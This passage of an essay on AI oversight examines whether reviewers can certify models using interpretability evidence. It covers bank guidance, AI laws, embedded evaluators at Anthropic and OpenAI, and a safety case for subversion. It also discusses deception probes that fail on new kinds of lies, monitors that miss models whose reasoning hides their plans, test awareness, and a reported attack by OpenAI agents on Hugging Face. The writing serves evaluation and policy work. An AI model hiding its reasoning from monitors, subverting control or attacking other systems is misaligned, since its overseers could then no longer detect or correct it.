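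A pessimist can answer that the experiment favoured success. The teachability filter had already removed concepts that another AI agent couldn't use, and the method could find only concepts that AlphaZero represents as directions. The students were among the best players in the world, working in a field where a computer can check every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Freiesleben also describes the philosopher Florian Boge's view that networks don't learn concepts at all, but develop substitutes that function like concepts in certain contexts and lack their wider connections. If Boge is right, some units may not represent anything a person could grasp.

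The number of units is a more immediate problem. Each grandmaster spent hours on three or four concepts, while an autoencoder can have a million units. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to describe a random sample of units, it produced a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% passed a test on held-out tokens.

A person's failure to learn a model's concept doesn't settle whether humans can learn it. The concept may be beyond human understanding, or the person may have seen too few examples. For the next few years, reviewers will probably have many units that they can measure but not name, because nobody could study most of a large model's units even if all of them were learnable.

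### Whether causes and effects are enough

A reviewer who knows which inputs activate unit 30028 and how removing it changes the output can check some claims without having a name for the unit. For example, the reviewer could confirm that removing it changes a pneumonia network's predicted risk by less than one percentage point on average for a hospital's patients. Ronge and colleagues similarly recommend shifting priorities from interpreting internal units to reliably predicting and controlling what a model does.

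An accurate name for a unit matters more when a claim extends to untested inputs. A reviewer who knows that a unit stands for the letters "coff" can predict that it will be active on "coffer". The reviewer couldn't predict this from a record of tests on "coffee" and "coffee shop" alone. A list of measured causes and effects supports only the kind of statistical claim that behavioural tests do, and that claim likewise depends on how the reviewer chose the inputs.

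A reviewer who knows a unit's effects but not what it represents can't certify that a lending model's reasons are lawful. The reviewer might find that the unit is active for 60% of applicants in one ethnic group and 20% in another, and that switching it off reverses many refusals. This would be good evidence that the unit contributes to unequal treatment, and the bank would have to respond to it. But even if the unit were equally active in every group, it could still represent something that the law forbids lenders to consider and that the bank's records don't include.

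## What reviewers of deployed systems are asked to certify and allowed to see

From 2011 until April 2026, the same federal guidance shaped how US banks reviewed their models, including the ones that score loan applicants. Three agencies then replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

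### Effective challenge in banking

The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", which the agencies define as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. An analyst who finds a fault in a lending model but can't persuade anyone to fix it has not provided effective challenge.

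Before a bank first uses a model, its reviewers would normally examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They would then compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The agencies accept that some models are hard to assess from theory, and suggest "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as more practical checks. A reviewer may therefore choose comparison over internal evidence, but could then miss a fault like the one in the pneumonia networks, because the simpler models had learned the same thing about asthma. The agencies do warn that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that several models can share a weakness if they depend on the same data.

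Many banks buy their models, and a vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to check its results. A bank that can't get information about the design and data will probably have to rely mostly on checking the results.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a generative chatbot that answers their questions. As of July 2026, a request for information about the excluded systems was still only planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era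 of AI* (2026).

### What AI laws and pledges ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system in use must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article doesn't define how faithful an interpretation has to be, so a company could arguably comply by supplying heat maps. The tests on randomised networks showed that some heat maps look much the same even when the model has learned nothing.

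Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and attack-test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit before release. Seth and Sankarapu read both Article 55 and SB-53 as allowing a developer to comply with test results and documents, without giving anyone internal evidence.

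In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

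### The comparison of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the level of access that the accepted evidence seems to assume with the highest level that four established evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if evaluators had enough access, amber if a controlled arrangement could provide it, and red if nobody was providing it on any scale.

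Sixteen instruments received amber ratings and three received red: SB-53, a group of articles in the AI Act that includes Article 14, and SB-1047, a stricter Californian bill that never became law. Singapore's AI Verify scheme was rated partly green because it tests for properties such as bias and robustness. A UN resolution received no rating.

These ratings need some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the legal texts, and their appendix refers to four red ratings while their table has three, apparently because they counted SB-1047 twice. More seriously, they list the same accepted evidence (tests and documents) for Article 55 and SB-53, yet rate one amber and the other red.

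SB-53 requires a developer to report how it assessed catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu rate the law red because they infer that the report is meaningful only if the developer can show that its model has no hidden objectives and no early signs of escaping control. A developer could reasonably reply that the law only requires it to describe its assessment. The survey is decent evidence that outside reviewers rarely see a model's internals, but weaker evidence that the law requires anyone to certify that a model has no hidden fault.

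Their claim that behavioural evidence can't establish such an absence doesn't depend on the ratings, since a model with a hidden fault can leave the same record as a sound one. But this doesn't show that internal evidence can establish it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho later found that such probes could do no better than chance on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Seth and Sankarapu also cite the 2025 auditing game as a success for teams with interpretability tools. But the losing team had neither the model's weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because of the tools.

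They admit that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap, and propose a voluntary trial. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons in a stated context. It would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises requests the model should refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- a patching experiment that identifies the components the model needs in order to refuse
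- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

An outside reviewer would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result even if the evidence did not replicate. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models. They also warn that a developer might train a model to pass the probe.

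The trial seems worth running, but it wouldn't test the claims that motivated it. A model could refuse every request for help with weapons, using the mechanism the developer described, and still have a hidden objective. The trial excludes claims that can't be checked on a set of examples, and the claim that a model has no hidden objective usually can't be checked that way.

### Internal evidence in release reviews

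Developers look at internal evidence when they assess their own models. Anthropic, for example, searched the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs of test awareness. The result supports the claim that the model often internally represents that it is being tested and that this has some influence on its choices. Outsiders would need the model's activations to check this, so most readers have to trust Anthropic's report.

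Outside reviewers have mostly worked from other material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence the public didn't have: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which ones they can't fully check.

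METR saw more in a pilot exercise. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Raw reasoning is still output, however, so this access didn't provide internal evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that testing the model alone would not reveal these risks.

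In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". By December, the two companies had acted quite differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, says the six have work laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

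OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals. Further terms appear in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

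| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information close to what Anthropic's risk staff see | Its own assessments. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models and periods: code, training data, available reasoning, and unfinished versions it can query | Two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
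| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work,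 that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

The critics seem to be right that OpenAI's scheme falls short of what Altman promised, but it still gives outsiders much more than a finished model to query. The restriction on employees could matter a great deal, because Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which should discourage refusals that look bad, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

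The division of work is also a problem for anyone who wants independent evidence from a model's internals. Of the four organisations, only Goodfire has the stated job of analysing internals, and it will do this mainly to help OpenAI debug its training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. Apollo and Transluce, which will judge safety claims for the public, will work mostly with outputs, reasoning and records.

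Bank regulators would also ask whether these reviewers are independent and whether they can get anything changed. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. But it is directly paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. It can appeal any restrictions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report.

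Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, so its six weeks will run into 2027. So far, the terms of these schemes are easier to compare than their results.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports each claim. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents.

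Apollo's task at OpenAI shows how such an argument might look. The main worry is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' attempts to align or control it. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, which amount to these:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attacks don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
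4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Reviewers need training records to check the first claim and behavioural evidence to check the second and third. The fourth claim affects how much that behavioural evidence supports them, because a record with no attempts means little if nobody could have noticed one.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a reviewer gives a model a 10% chance of being subversive. If a subversive model's written reasoning reveals its plans, the tests and the monitors each have a 90% chance of catching it, independently. But there is a 30% chance that its reasoning reveals nothing, and then both will miss it. The probability that a subversive model has a clean record is

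0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307

If the checks never flag a sound model, a clean record lowers the probability the reviewer assigns to subversion from 10% to 3.3%. More checks of the same kind could not lower it below 3.2%, because they all depend on readable reasoning.

Internal evidence could help. Suppose a probe on the model's activations catches half of all subversive models, whatever they write. If the model also passes the probe, the probability that it is subversive falls to 1.7%. Even a probe this weak helps more than any number of extra behavioural tests, because it can catch subversive models that those tests miss. But the reviewer needs a reason to believe that the probe catches half, ideally from a test on models known to be subversive.

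Laying the argument out like this stops a developer from presenting two clean records as independent when one weakness could explain both, but it doesn't make the evidence any better.

A developer can also argue that its safeguards would contain the model even if the model were subversive. Seth and Sankarapu note that this bounds the risk only as long as the safeguards hold. Claiming that the safeguards would contain the model is different from claiming that the model is sound, and a reviewer should endorse whichever claim the evidence supports.

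### Whether reports use internal evidence from the right case

Reviewers given internal evidence may still not use it properly. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, with a language model as the reviewer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from AI policy documents, with a different package of evidence for each report. Each report identified issues in the passage and cited evidence for its findings.

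Some packages contained notes on the passage's text. Others contained labelled sparse-autoencoder features, logit-lens readings and other internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, which had processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in internal evidence from a different passage.

People then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. "Misuse" means overreading or overciting internal evidence, or relying on irrelevant evidence, so a low misuse score is better.

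| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports were about as correct, but their claims were less closely tied to the passage. Supplying both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports, but the reason is unclear because that package also held about 23 items, compared with three for the notes alone. The reports in the first row scored perfectly on misuse because they had no internal evidence to misuse.

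The most worrying result came when the internal evidence was swapped for evidence from the wrong passage. The model cited almost as many items per report (9.65) as it did with evidence from the right passage (10.13), and a slightly larger share of the available sparse-autoencoder features (96% versus 93%). In 39 of the 60 reports, the reviewers gave ratings of at least 4 for both the correctness of the findings and the misuse of evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

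The reports stayed mostly correct because the model could work out the answer from the passage without the internal evidence. A reviewer looking for a hidden objective has no passage from which to work out the answer. If the internal evidence came from the wrong model or version, a report might cite it just as confidently, and nothing else in the report would reveal the mistake.

Yoo also ran patching experiments to see which of Gemma's activations affected its answers on two simple tasks about policy language. Patching identified a few places for one task, but none when the prompt had a different format, and none for the other task. The reports cited readable labels freely, even though these results show how little causal support the labels had. The writer had no access to the patching results, so the citations don't show that the writer ignored better evidence.

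The experiment used a small language model, and a careful human expert or a better model might have noticed the swap. Whoever commissions a review could use Yoo's method to test the reviewer, by putting some internal evidence from the wrong model into the file and seeing whether the reviewer objects.
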